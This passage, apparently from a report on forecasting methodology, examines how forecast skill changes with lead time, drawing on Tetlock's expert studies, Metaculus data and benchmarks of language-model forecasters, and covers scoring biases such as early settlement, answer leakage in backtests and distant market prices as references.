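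Sorting forecasts by how long each question actually took to settle brings the same bias into a skill curve. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026), a study of Metaculus questions from 2015 to August 2024, warns against this and had to exclude 35 events to avoid it. In the example, suppose everybody says 47% on opening day. The forecasts with lead times under six years all turn out to belong to "yes" questions and score 0.28, while those with the full six years belong to "no" questions and score 0.22. The score seems to improve with lead time even though every forecast is identical. Rethink Priorities measured PredictionBook's lead times up to when questions actually settled, so early "yes" answers may explain part of the improvement there and part of the shortage of "yes" outcomes at long range.

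Early settlement can also reward dishonest forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen describe a question that has a 10% chance of settling as "yes" after two weeks and otherwise settles as "no" after a year. A website averages each forecaster's daily Brier scores over the days the question was open. Someone who says p for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards has an expected score of

0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

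because two bad weeks count for everything if the question settles early and for only 2/52 of the average if it doesn't. The honest answer of 10% gives 0.081, while the best answer, 74%, gives 0.026. Sempere and Lawsen show that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, used a score of this kind. They also report that one team had pointed out the flaw during the IARPA tournament, but other participants voted against correcting it. Its effect on the tournament's results was probably small, in their judgement. A website can repair the score by weighting each day as a fraction of the planned range, which has the same effect as Metaculus's rule of scoring the days after an early settlement as zero.

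AI researchers often meet the problem in backtests, where a model forecasts events that have already happened. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can infer that the answer is not "yes", since she would have turned 100 in 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one AI forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, had settled early in a way that revealed the answer. They recommend keeping only questions for which an analyst could by now have verified every possible answer. This rule excludes a lot of data, and recent work doesn't always follow it. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Murphy tested AI systems on questions from late 2025 that had settled by April 2026. Only about 100 of the 250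 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites in each round had settled by then. Since just 12% of them settled as "yes", early "yes" answers can make up only a small share of that test.

### Drawing an honest skill curve

A skill curve that avoids these distortions starts with forecasts frozen at fixed lead times, such as 30 days, one year and five years before a question's deadline. On a deadline question, lead time has to be measured to the deadline, because the settlement date depends on the answer. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) shows the method on a small scale. It froze several ways of predicting whether a chatbot would mention particular brands, then scored them on answers from hours to weeks later. A check after one round suggested a simpler method, which was added to the next round as a challenger. Eight hours ahead, the simpler method scored 0.026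 and the earlier model 0.059. Metaculus's spot scores also use a frozen forecast, the one standing at a specified time.

Forecasts made at the same point in a question's life can have different lead times. *TimeSeek* (2026) scores AI models one day after a prediction market opens, at set fractions of its life, and one day before it closes. The day after opening may be a week before one market closes and a year before another. The results are useful for seeing how models do as a market matures, but they don't show how skill changes with lead time.

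The curve should include every question whose deadline has passed, even those that settled early, and no others. A five-year point therefore needs questions that opened at least five years ago. Questions with no deadline, such as "when will X happen?", are even harder to use. The forecaster has some date in mind, but *Time preference effects in forecasting* points out that an analyst cannot observe it.

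The reference forecast has to be one that somebody could have used on the day of the forecast. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) does this by comparing its numerical model with the frequency of spikes in its training period and with the official forecasts of Australia's electricity market operator. A base rate from a small recent sample would be a poor substitute. In Murphy's test, 25% of the 20 questions about armed conflict in the first round settled as "yes", but none of the 20 in the second round did, two weeks later.

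Forecasters should be compared on the same questions. Murphy ran twelve versions of AI forecasting systems on 400 questions, up to five times each. The question accounted for 62% of the variance in scores and the system for less than 3%. The remaining 35% came from differences between repeated runs and from particular systems doing better on particular questions. A gap between two forecasters who answered different questions may therefore reflect the questions more than the forecasters. For example, xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 2.8 points below Murphy's system on a scale where 100 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 50. But Grok had answered only the first of two rounds, and on that round the gap was 1.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

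Pairing two models' scores by question can also reveal differences that separate averages hide. In Li and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183 (95% interval 0.173 to 0.193), while the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.192 (0.181 to 0.203). The intervals overlap, but the newer model was significantly worse when Li and colleagues averaged the differences between the two models' scores on each question. Each question's difficulty affects both models, so it largely cancels in the subtraction.

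Using the same questions at every lead time is harder, because deadline questions drop out as they settle. Of the 1,000 six-year questions above, about 590 are still open one year before the deadline. An analyst who kept only those would discard every question that had already settled as "yes". A forecaster who gave every question 10% on opening day would score 0.09 on the remaining questions and 0.38 on the full set. It is safer to include every question that was open at each lead time, and to compare the forecaster with the reference on those questions. State questions don't have this problem, because none settles early.

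The analyst must then estimate how much of the curve is due to luck. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the skill score. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the scores gives an interval. The draws need to take whole questions rather than single forecasts, because errors on the same question are correlated. For example, Murphy's 200 questions from statistical databases yield 591 outcomes at lead times of 7, 30 and 90 days. Some questions also appear in both rounds, so the 400 in the test include only 355 different ones.

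Errors on different questions go together too when one event affects many outcomes. Rethink Priorities expects the pandemic to have affected many forecasts from 2015, whatever their topic. Paleka and colleagues imagine an AI system that forecasts the politics of 2025 from September 2024 and assumes one candidate's victory throughout. It has about an even chance of an excellent score and an even chance of a terrible one, and a single test period cannot separate the gamble from skill. A standard formula gives the scale of the problem. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the average score is only as informative as

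n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With 1,000 questions and a correlation of just 0.05, that is about 20.

Resampling therefore has to be done by period as well as by question. The study of electricity prices resamples blocks of three consecutive days to keep together the days affected by an event that lasts a day or two. Longer lead times need longer blocks. The outcomes of five-year forecasts made in consecutive months depend on almost the same five years of events, and a ten-year record contains only two five-year periods that don't overlap. Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate test periods with different forecast dates, so that a shock such as an election result is unknown to the forecaster in only one of them.

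The skill horizon needs its own interval, which the analyst can get by finding the horizon in each bootstrap draw. This interval is often wide because skill curves tend to flatten before they reach zero. Rauba and colleagues found that the skill of weather forecasts fell quickly for the first 10 to 15 days and slowly after that. When skill declines that slowly, a small change in the data can move the point where it reaches zero by many days. A small sample also makes the horizon look too short if the analyst defines it as the point where skill stops being statistically significant. It helps to report both the longest lead time at which the interval for skill lies entirely above zero and the shortest at which it lies entirely below some negligible value, such as 0.05. Between the two, it is unclear whether useful skill remains. If skill is still clearly positive at the longest lead time in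 the record, the analyst can give only a lower bound for the horizon, such as "more than five years".

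## How far ahead experts and crowds have forecast

People seldom record political forecasts and then wait years to score them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began doing so on a large scale in the 1980s and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014).

### Expert Political Judgment

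Each expert made forecasts about four countries, two within their specialty and two outside it. Most questions offered three possible futures, such as a ruling party losing its majority, keeping it or strengthening it. Experts rated each future from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10, as Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Other questions covered economic growth, inflation, defence spending and weapons programmes, at lead times of one to 25 years. When Tetlock's book came out, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due, so its "long-term" results are mostly for three to five years ahead.

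*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a review for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, compares these results with those for one to two years ahead. The experts' calibration error grew from 0.023 to 0.026, and their discrimination fell from 0.027 to 0.021. In Tetlock's system, a discrimination score of 0.01 means that forecasts accounted for about 6% of the variation in outcomes, so the experts' share fell from about 16% to about 13%. Muehlhauser had expected a bigger drop.

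Those figures imply an uncertainty term of about 0.17, which is enough for a rough skill score against the base rate. The experts' score is (0.027 − 0.023) / 0.17, or 0.02, at the shorter lead times and −0.03 at the longer ones, so they had almost no skill even at the shorter ones. People forecasting outside their specialty scored within 0.01 of zero at both. This fits the summary in the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* that many forecasts barely beat guessing and that extending past trends usually worked better. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) also reports that the experts' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 12 percentage points on average, and by more than 20 on long-term questions in their own fields.

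Tetlock's original project presented no data on forecasts beyond three to five years, as he and his colleagues have since pointed out. Many readers nonetheless took his book about it to have settled whether long-range forecasting is possible. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, introducing a talk by Tetlock, wrote that the book had shown accurate long-term political forecasting to be all but impossible. Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* says that expert accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", but a decline over five years is no evidence about accuracy at ten or 25 years.

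### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years ahead

The project did include some longer forecasts, which Tetlock had collected as a sideline. The last of the 25-year ones came due in 2022, though a question about nuclear war runs until 2097. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates (countries, plus one entry for terrorist groups) would officially declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a border would change or a region would secede. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts on a topic if they said they had worked or published on it, which gave four proliferation experts in 1988 and eleven in 1997, along with nine experts on borders.

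The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and chose from eleven probabilities (0%, 10%, 20% and so on). The organisers told them to round estimates below 5% down to zero, and as a result 65% of all answers were zero. This rounding barely affects Brier scores, because the square of a 4% error is tiny, but a log score gives an infinite penalty if even one event happens after a forecast of zero. Tetlock and colleagues therefore replaced every 0 with 1% before calculating log scores.

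Their published averages allow a skill score at each lead time:

| Forecasts | Years ahead | Share that came true | Forecasters' Brier score | Base rate's Brier score | Skill against base rate | Skill against "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borders, all forecasters | 5 | 10% | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| | 10 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| | 25 | 23% | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
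| Proliferation, experts | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| | 10 | 10% | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| | 25 | 12% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Skill rises between five and ten years and then falls, although the raw scores get worse at every step from year five. Much of that worsening comes from the longer deadlines, which make the outcomes less certain.

Nobody could have known these base rates in 1988 or 1997, so the comparison is harsh on the forecasters. Anyone could have predicted "no change" at the time, and against that reference the border forecasts still have a skill of 0.35 after 25 years. The fair figure probably lies between the skill scores against these two references.

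Tetlock and colleagues round their scores to two decimals, which matters most for the zero skill at five years. The average forecasts and their spread give a finer estimate, because the mean squared error of a group of forecasts is the squared gap between their average and the outcome, plus their variance. Only one proliferation question resolved "yes" within five years, the 1997 question about Pakistan, which tested weapons in 1998. Experts gave it 58% on average, with a standard deviation of 28 points, for a score of 0.42² + 0.28², or about 0.25. They gave the others 3% on average, with a standard deviation of 11 points, for a score of about 0.013. Averaging one question like Pakistan's with 41 of the others gives 0.019, against 0.023 for the base rate. The resulting skill is roughly 0.2 and depends almost entirely on the Pakistan question.

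Expertise improved forecasts of nuclear proliferation but made almost no difference to forecasts of border changes. Non-experts' skill scores on proliferation were 0.33 at ten years and 0.20 at 25, well below the experts', and nearly all of the difference was in discrimination. On borders, experts averaged 0.097 over all three lead times and non-experts 0.092. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues accept the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that proliferation has more regular causes. A country needs certain technology and certain motives to build a bomb, whereas borders move for many different local reasons.

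The reply also reports the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not, a measure that doesn't depend on the base rate. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. For proliferation experts, the figure fell from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, and for non-experts from 0.93 to 0.89. For borders it fell further, from 0.86 to 0.75, which is still much better than guessing.

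The average of enough people's forecasts also beat both the typical individual and the base rate in each domain and at each lead time, and the gain was largest at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that at that range most of the disagreement between forecasters was random error, which averaging removes.

### Extending the curve to fifty years

Tetlock and colleagues also projected the scores beyond 25 years, by fitting a curve in which the Brier score at lead time t is

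score(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^(−β))

Here α is the lead time at which the score would reach 0.5, and β sets how steeply it rises. On this curve, just after year 50, the border forecasts score the same as always forecasting 50%. The proliferation experts would still score comfortably better than that after a century.

Always saying 50% is a poor reference for these questions. It scores 0.25 at every lead time, while "no change" scored 0.10 on borders at five years and 0.23 at 25, so a forecaster could beat 50/50 for decades by always predicting no change. Measured against 50/50, the border forecasts have a skill of 0.40 at year 25, over three times their skill against the base rate. If their skill against the base rate kept falling at the pace it fell between years ten and 25, it would reach zero a little over thirty years ahead. That is also a crude extrapolation, and skill curves often flatten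 out before they reach zero, but it shows how much the estimated limit depends on the reference.

Another problem is that the curve approaches 1 at very long lead times, which is the score of someone who is always certain and always wrong. A forecaster who knew less and less would fall back on the base rate and score no worse than 0.25 on average. With data at only three lead times, many other curves would fit about as well.

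### Easy questions, few events

Tetlock and colleagues contrast their results with what they call radical scepticism, the view that forecasting world politics decades ahead is futile. Sceptics can object that the questions were easy. Anyone who read a good newspaper in 1997 could have dismissed Sweden and Brazil as future nuclear powers, and the many near-zero forecasts for such countries make the scores look better.

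Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they picked slow-moving topics to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, but they report that the proliferation experts still beat non-experts when only hard cases count. They define hard cases as the three countries that went nuclear (India, Pakistan and North Korea), those three plus Iran, or a longer list with Iraq, Syria and Libya. The first list is a weak test because all three countries built the bomb, so whoever gives higher probabilities scores better. The longer list is a better test because it also penalizes false alarms. On average, experts gave North Korea a 72% chance of going nuclear within 25 years and non-experts gave it 52%, while for Iraq the experts were lower, at 37% against 49%. On Iran, the experts were slightly further from the outcome, at 52% against 46%.

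The other objection is that the experts' lead over non-experts could be luck. The published significance test finds this very unlikely, but it treats 126 combinations of country, year and lead time as separate cases. Those combinations cover only 23 countries or groups, and all of the "yes" answers come from three of them. India and Pakistan also tested in the same year, with Pakistan second. The evidence is therefore much weaker than the test implies.

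Tetlock and colleagues tried to gauge the role of luck by rescoring the forecasts against alternative histories. If Iran had gone nuclear after 2008, the experts' lead would have grown slightly. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had also acquired the weapons, the lead would have narrowed but survived. In 1997, proliferation experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and non-experts put it at 13%. The experts scored better because no weapon was used. Had one been used in that decade, they would have scored 0.85 and the non-experts 0.73 over the 10- and 25-year questions combined, where lower is better. Whoever gives a catastrophe the lowest probability will score best until it happens, so a good record on such questions is weak evidence that the low probability was right.

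One proposal is for sceptics and optimists to commit to numbers in advance. For example, a sceptic might expect experts to have no advantage beyond five years, give or take 0.1 standard deviations, while an optimist might expect an advantage of 0.20, give or take 0.15. The observed advantage on proliferation was 0.40, which differs from the sceptic's prediction by four times the sceptic's margin and from the optimist's by about one and a third times the optimist's margin. But over half of the questions were about borders, and experts had no advantage on those.

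### The Good Judgment Project

There is much more evidence on shorter lead times. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the IARPA tournament. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 of its forecasts, made by 2,860 volunteers on 344 questions over three years. The questions stayed open for 114 days on average and 549 at most. IARPA avoided questions about events that seemed less than 10% or more than 90% likely.

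Accuracy and confidence both rose as the closing date approached, with confidence only slightly too high throughout. Overall, the volunteers were 65.4% sure of their favoured outcome and right 63.3% of the time. Their Brier score was 0.14 in the last week of a question and 0.10 on the last day. The tournament used the original 0-to-2 scale, and if these scores do too, they are 0.07 and 0.05 on the modern 0-to-1 scale. Overconfidence was worst early in a question's run, when people who were more than 95% sure were especially likely to be wrong.

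Superforecasters seem to have kept their skill for longer. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo 2019) quotes Tetlock's finding that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than regular forecasters were 100 days ahead. The Open Philanthropy review includes a chart, from an unpublished report to IARPA, that uses the same sorting measure as the 25-year study. About 375 days before a question closed, regular forecasters did roughly no better than guessing. Superforecasters did much better, and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser infers that their accuracy might decline fairly slowly beyond a year.

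That is possible, but the chart is least reliable at its longest lead times. Only questions that stayed open for more than a year can have a forecast from 375 days before closing, and few did. Those questions may differ from the rest. If the analysts counted days back from when each question actually closed, early "yes" answers would also distort the comparison.

Regular forecasters were guessing after one year, while the people in the 25-year study could still tell likely border changes from unlikely ones after 25. The choice of questions explains much of this difference. IARPA excluded events that were nearly certain or nearly impossible, whereas most answers in the 25-year study were zeros, and most of those zeros were right. A skill horizon therefore depends on the questions as much as on the people answering them.

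### Metaculus at fixed times before settlement

Metaculus has more questions and a longer record. Figures from around 2023 give the Brier score of its crowd forecast at fixed times before each question settled. They also give the score of the site's own algorithm, which combines the same users' forecasts differently.

| Time before settlement | Questions | Crowd forecast | Metaculus's algorithm |
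|---|---|---|---|
| At settlement | 1,710 | 0.092 | 0.087 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 0.106 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 0.109 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 0.111 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 0.104 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 | 0.182 |

The crowd's score worsens gradually over the first year, improves at three years, and is much worse at five. The first-year trend is believable because each row covers hundreds of questions. The improvement at three years, like the one on PredictionBook, probably comes from a change in the mix of questions, since Metaculus questions that stay open longer settle as "yes" less often. The five-year score is based on only eight questions, so a single forecast of 90% on a question that settled as "no" adds 0.10 to the average.

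The figures don't include a base rate for each row, and lead time is measured back from the date each question actually settled, so the data support a modest claim about the first year and hardly any claim about the fifth year.

### Why older forecasts are hard to grade

Since at least the 1960s, governments, companies and research institutes have published forecasts that look decades ahead. Muehlhauser tried to grade these old forecasts, rather than wait for new ones to come due, and found that very little could be learned from them.

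Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources for checking it disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Most forecasters gave no probabilities, and words like "likely" mean very different things to different people. Without probabilities, nobody can tell whether a forecaster whose predictions came true half the time was 50% sure of them, and so well calibrated, or 90% sure and badly overconfident.

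There was also seldom a reference forecast, so an analyst can't tell hard predictions from obvious ones. The forecasters had little reason to be careful. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people behind even the best-known exercises, or their funders, ever checked the results.

Open Philanthropy then paid for a new study of more than 400 old long-range forecasts, but the graders treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. One forecast from 1978 was that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be in work in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which is fairly close, but the graders marked the forecast wrong because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985. They also gave a 1975 description of the space-communication antennas of 1985 an error of 13 years, because the antennas were already in place in 1972. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions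 from the study, though the forecasts could be useful to someone who grades them differently.

In 2019 Muehlhauser knew of no study that had scored a large and varied set of forecasts made ten or more years ahead without such problems. An update from March 2023 points readers to the 25-year study, which avoids several of them by using numerical probabilities, mostly precise questions and reference forecasts for comparison. But it covers only two topics and at most 47 people.

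## How AI forecasting systems do at different lead times

Forecasters built on language models have a much shorter record than the experts in Tetlock's studies. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the best of them equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions. However, most of those questions settle within weeks or months. Alexander adds that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less traditional questions.

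### From question to probability

A language-model forecaster usually starts with the question, the rules for settling it and the date of the forecast. It then searches the web or a news archive, reads what it finds and often searches again. Next it reasons towards a probability, for example by starting from a base rate and adjusting it for recent news. Because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, many systems repeat the reasoning several times and combine the results. Metaculus has run 42 bots that mostly work this way. Each searches the internet, runs a prompt of about 30 lines five times and submits a combination of the five forecasts.

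Lead time matters most in the search step. The day before a football match, the news covers injuries and line-ups, while a year before there is only general background. Lead time also affects the reasoning step, because the system has to judge how much can change in the time left. Repeating the forecast works the same way at any lead time. It removes random differences between runs but can't correct a mistaken assumption they all share, and such assumptions probably matter more when there is little news.

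Some developers separate the research from the forecast. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent research 1,499 questions in late October 2025, all due to settle by the end of December. Language models then gave probabilities in a single step from the stored research. About 29% of the questions settled as "yes", so always forecasting the base rate would score 0.206. GPT-5 scored 0.149, a skill score of 0.28. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, using GPT-5's research, scored 0.134, a skill score of 0.35. This suggests that the reasoning step alone can noticeably affect skill at lead times of up to ten weeks.

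Results for AlphaBet, a system from October 2026, show more fully what each step contributes. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, started from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model that can search a dated news archive, read articles and run code. They trained it to forecast by rewarding good Brier scores. Their questions can have several possible answers, and they score forecasts on Brier's original 0-to-2 scale. On their main test, giving every answer the same probability scores 0.771.

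| | Question only | With articles the untrained model found | With articles AlphaBet found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| AlphaBet | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Without news, the untrained model did worse than assigning equal probabilities to all outcomes. Reading articles improved the scores of both the trained and untrained versions by 0.10 or more. Training improved the score by about 0.06 when both versions read the same articles, while the better articles AlphaBet found improved it by only about 0.015.

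### Prophet Arena: ahead of the market early, behind it late

Yang and colleagues' Prophet Arena is the best-known comparison of AI forecasts and market prices at different lead times. It adds 20 Kalshi events a day, and the published results cover 1,367 events that settled before 11 October 2025. At each scheduled forecast time, every model receives the same news, market prices and trading volumes, so differences between models reflect how they use information rather than how well they search for it.

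Forecasts and market prices both became more accurate as settlement approached. Several leading models had better Brier scores than the market far from settlement, but the market overtook them close to settlement because prices reacted faster to breaking news. Yang and colleagues suggest that models are good at combining broad background knowledge when there is little fresh information.

They drew two lessons for scoring. The first is to leave out forecasts made less than three hours before settlement. Some sports markets stay open during the match, so traders can watch the score while the models work from a package of news that someone else collected, and the test then measures access to live information. The second is not to compare raw Brier scores across lead times, since the same event may be very uncertain a week ahead and nearly certain a few hours ahead. They use the market price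 at the time of each forecast as the reference instead.

The models' early lead over the market is evidence of skill, but they could see the market price, and improving on it is easier than forecasting from scratch. The lead was also too small to make money. Betting one dollar on each contract according to GPT-5's forecasts returned 94 cents on average, the best return among the five models in the main comparison. Sports make up 76% of the events, and because match dates are known in advance, the result mostly avoids the problem of early settlement. However, it is weak evidence of how well the models would forecast wars or new technologies.

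### Training and testing on several dates

In training, a forecasting model usually makes one forecast for each past event. AlphaBet instead forecasts each event on several dates, using only the news published by then, and every forecast is scored against the eventual outcome. Its 1,028 training events yielded 3,965 forecasts. Ye and colleagues also trained a version that forecast each event on only one date, with the dates split evenly among early, middle and late. The version trained on several dates scored 0.626, and the single-date version scored 0.668.

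The difference grew with lead time, from 0.017 within three days of settlement to 0.035 at three to seven days, 0.051 at seven to 14 days and 0.072 beyond 14 days. This suggests that a model learns something from practice on early dates that it doesn't learn from practice on a single date. But raw score differences can be larger when the outcome is uncertain, so the gain in skill may rise less steeply. The test events came from March to May 2026, so even the longest lead times were probably no more than a few months. On the log score, AlphaBet was still 0.40 worse than the crowd's forecast.

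Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF*, tested 16 models on a wider range of tasks. For Polymarket events, they collected forecasts at six points, from 100% to 10% of a question's time remaining. Models that received news improved steadily as settlement approached. As in TimeSeek, though, these points are shares of each question's duration, not lead times.

LEAF's other tasks have fixed lead times, and they show again why raw accuracy is a poor guide. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with access to news, predicted which of three categories a weather change would fall into. It was right 68% of the time three days ahead and 78% seven days ahead, yet its average error on the hourly values rose from 0.78 to 0.92 standard deviations. The most likely explanation is that one category was more common at seven days and so easier to guess.

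The longest lead time in LEAF is six months, for forecasts of the direction of 40 medium-sized companies' share prices. Claude Opus 5 chose the correct category out of three 42% of the time three months ahead and 60% of the time six months ahead. The older Claude Opus 4.6 was correct 32% and 29% of the time. Each figure is based on 234 forecasts, but share prices tend to rise and fall together, so there were far fewer than 234 independent outcomes. A model that tended to predict rises would look skilful in a rising market. When the task was to predict exact share prices, repeating the last known price was more accurate than any model.

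### Distance from the training cutoff

A language model learns from text up to a certain date, its training cutoff. Its forecasts can get worse as that date recedes, even if the lead time stays the same. The two are easy to confuse because they add up:

time from cutoff to settlement = time from cutoff to forecast + lead time

If a model's training data ended on 1 January and it makes a forecast on 1 June about 1 July, the lead time is one month, but the model's training data is six months old when the question resolves. A search tool can fill in the five months before the forecast, though perhaps not completely. Yang and colleagues cite two studies in which models got worse over time even when they could look up news.

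In a test without search, the model has no information newer than its training data, so it is in effect forecasting from its cutoff. Li and colleagues' test on Polymarket questions mixes the two causes in this way, and they acknowledge that they treat questions that settle weeks after the cutoff as equivalent to those that settle months after it.

Their comparison of older and newer questions doesn't separate the causes either. All four Claude models scored slightly better on questions that settled from 30 June 2025 onwards than on questions that settled before 2025, whose answers they could have memorised. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, scored 0.183 on the newer questions and 0.211 on the older ones. The two sets contain different questions, which may explain the result. Three of the four models also have listed training cutoffs after 30 June 2025 (July 2025, August 2025 and January 2026),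 so some of the newer questions had settled before those models' training data ended.

Memory can inflate results much more than this comparison suggests. Tan and colleagues found that models predicted share-price trends 147% better, in relative terms, on data from January 2023 to June 2024 than on live data from after their cutoffs. Lead time does not explain that difference. Comparing models of different ages also mixes causes, because the older model's knowledge is more out of date at every lead time. It is cleaner to compare one model's forecasts of the same events at different lead times, with up-to-date news each time, as in AlphaBet's test and Prophet Arena.

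*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids the cutoff problem by having models forecast simulated games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations compete. Models received a written report on the game at turn 60 and forecast what would be true 30 to 210 turns later. They could not look up or recall the outcomes, because each game's later turns stayed hidden from them.

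Nine models had average Brier scores of 0.205 at 30 turns, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210 turns. Their skill scores against a constant 50% forecast were 0.18, −0.15 and −0.06. Skill against the base rate can't be higher, because the base rate never scores worse than 0.25. The models became overconfident at long range. In a related analysis of forecasts about the civilisations' treasuries, about half of the outcomes at the two longest lead times fell below the models' 10th percentile, when only about 10% should have. The no-change forecaster of the border crossing was also overconfident at long range.

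The questions come from only 11 games, so one unusual game affects many questions. Models that did well in the simulation tended to do well on real questions, but the correlation was only 0.43 across 30 models. The simulation is therefore good evidence that lead time alone can take away a language model's skill, but weak evidence about how quickly this happens in the real world.

### Why distant market prices are a poor reference

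A market price works as a reference because traders profit by correcting it. At long lead times, that profit may be too small to attract them, since their money is tied up until the question settles. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if an event happens within five years, the true chance is 2% and the price is 15 cents. A trader who knows this can buy the opposite contract for 85 cents and expect to receive 98 cents on average, a gain of about 15% over five years. A savings account at 5% a year would earn about 28%, so the trader has no financial reason to correct the price.

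If p is the true chance, r the yearly return available elsewhere and T the number of years to settlement, informed traders gain nothing by correcting any price between

p / (1 + r)ᵀ and 1 − (1 − p) / (1 + r)ᵀ

With r = 5% and no fees, the range widens quickly:

| Time to settlement | Range if the true chance is 2% | Range if the true chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.0%–2.4% | 49.8%–50.2% |
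| 1 year | 1.9%–6.7% | 47.6%–52.4% |
| 5 years | 1.6%–23% | 39%–61% |
| 10 years | 1.2%–40% | 31%–69% |

For unlikely events, nearly all of the possible error in the market price is overestimation. A forecaster who gives the five-year event its true 2% probability has an expected Brier score of 0.020, compared with 0.037 for the 15% price, so the forecaster's skill score against the market is 0.46. The forecaster needs only a reasonable base rate and no information that the traders lack, but couldn't profit from the difference. Interest on the money an exchange holds would narrow the range of prices that traders can't profitably correct, and fees would widen it.

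This makes "beating the market" a weak claim for questions that are years away, especially those about rare disasters, so a forecaster on such questions should also have to beat the base rate. The problem hardly affects Prophet Arena's sports events, because the money is tied up only briefly. Yang and colleagues treat prices as probabilities after adjusting only for fees, which would be a mistake for distant questions.

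Where market prices are a fair benchmark, AI systems rarely beat them. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives competitors the current market price. According to Dominus's (2026) analysis in *The Copier Line*, none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 2026 had reliably beaten that price.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

For lead times of more than two years, the available evidence shows how closely AI systems agree with people, not how accurate they are. Bright Line Watch, a research project that monitors American democracy, wrote 39 questions for Metaculus about possible threats to democracy, such as the president's officials defying a court order. Each question covers 2025–2026 and, separately, 2027–2028. Its report *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compares the Metaculus crowd's forecasts with those of three AI systems, Mantic, Preseen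 and FutureSearch.

The AI forecasts were closer to the crowd's at longer range. The correlation between the crowd and the median AI forecast was 0.30 for 2025–2026, which had at most six months left, and 0.88 for the later period, because many disagreements about 2025–2026 were over whether something had already happened. The crowd gave 7% to a senior military leader joining an election campaign, while Preseen gave 100% and FutureSearch 99%, having found a retired vice admiral who had filed to run for Congress. Metaculus resolved the question as "yes". But Preseen also gave 98% to a state losing its law against abusive lawsuits, where the crowd gave 3%, and Bright Line Watch judged the evidence insufficient.

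No such disputes are possible about 2027–2028. Many of the events had also happened in 2025–2026, which gave people and AI systems the same obvious clue. On the questions whose events had not yet happened, the correlation was 0.65. Some forecasts also differed widely, with the crowd giving a 66% chance that the president's net worth would reach four times its level before the presidency and the AI systems giving 14% to 31%.

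Bright Line Watch also surveyed 568 political scientists on six of the questions and adjusted their answers for their past pessimism. On whether officials would tell law enforcement to ignore a court order in 2027–2028, the experts and AI systems ranged from 11% to 24%, and the crowd said 45%. On whether at least two losing candidates would refuse to concede in 2026, the experts said 14% and the crowd 17%, while the AI systems ranged from 26% to 42%. The forecasts also differ in date, with Mantic's made on 16 June and the crowd's on 11 August (Bright Line Watch, *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales*, 2026).

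Nobody can say yet who was right about 2027–2028. Questions that resolve early will probably resolve "yes", so the first scores will favour whichever forecaster gave the higher probabilities.

### The longest scored record

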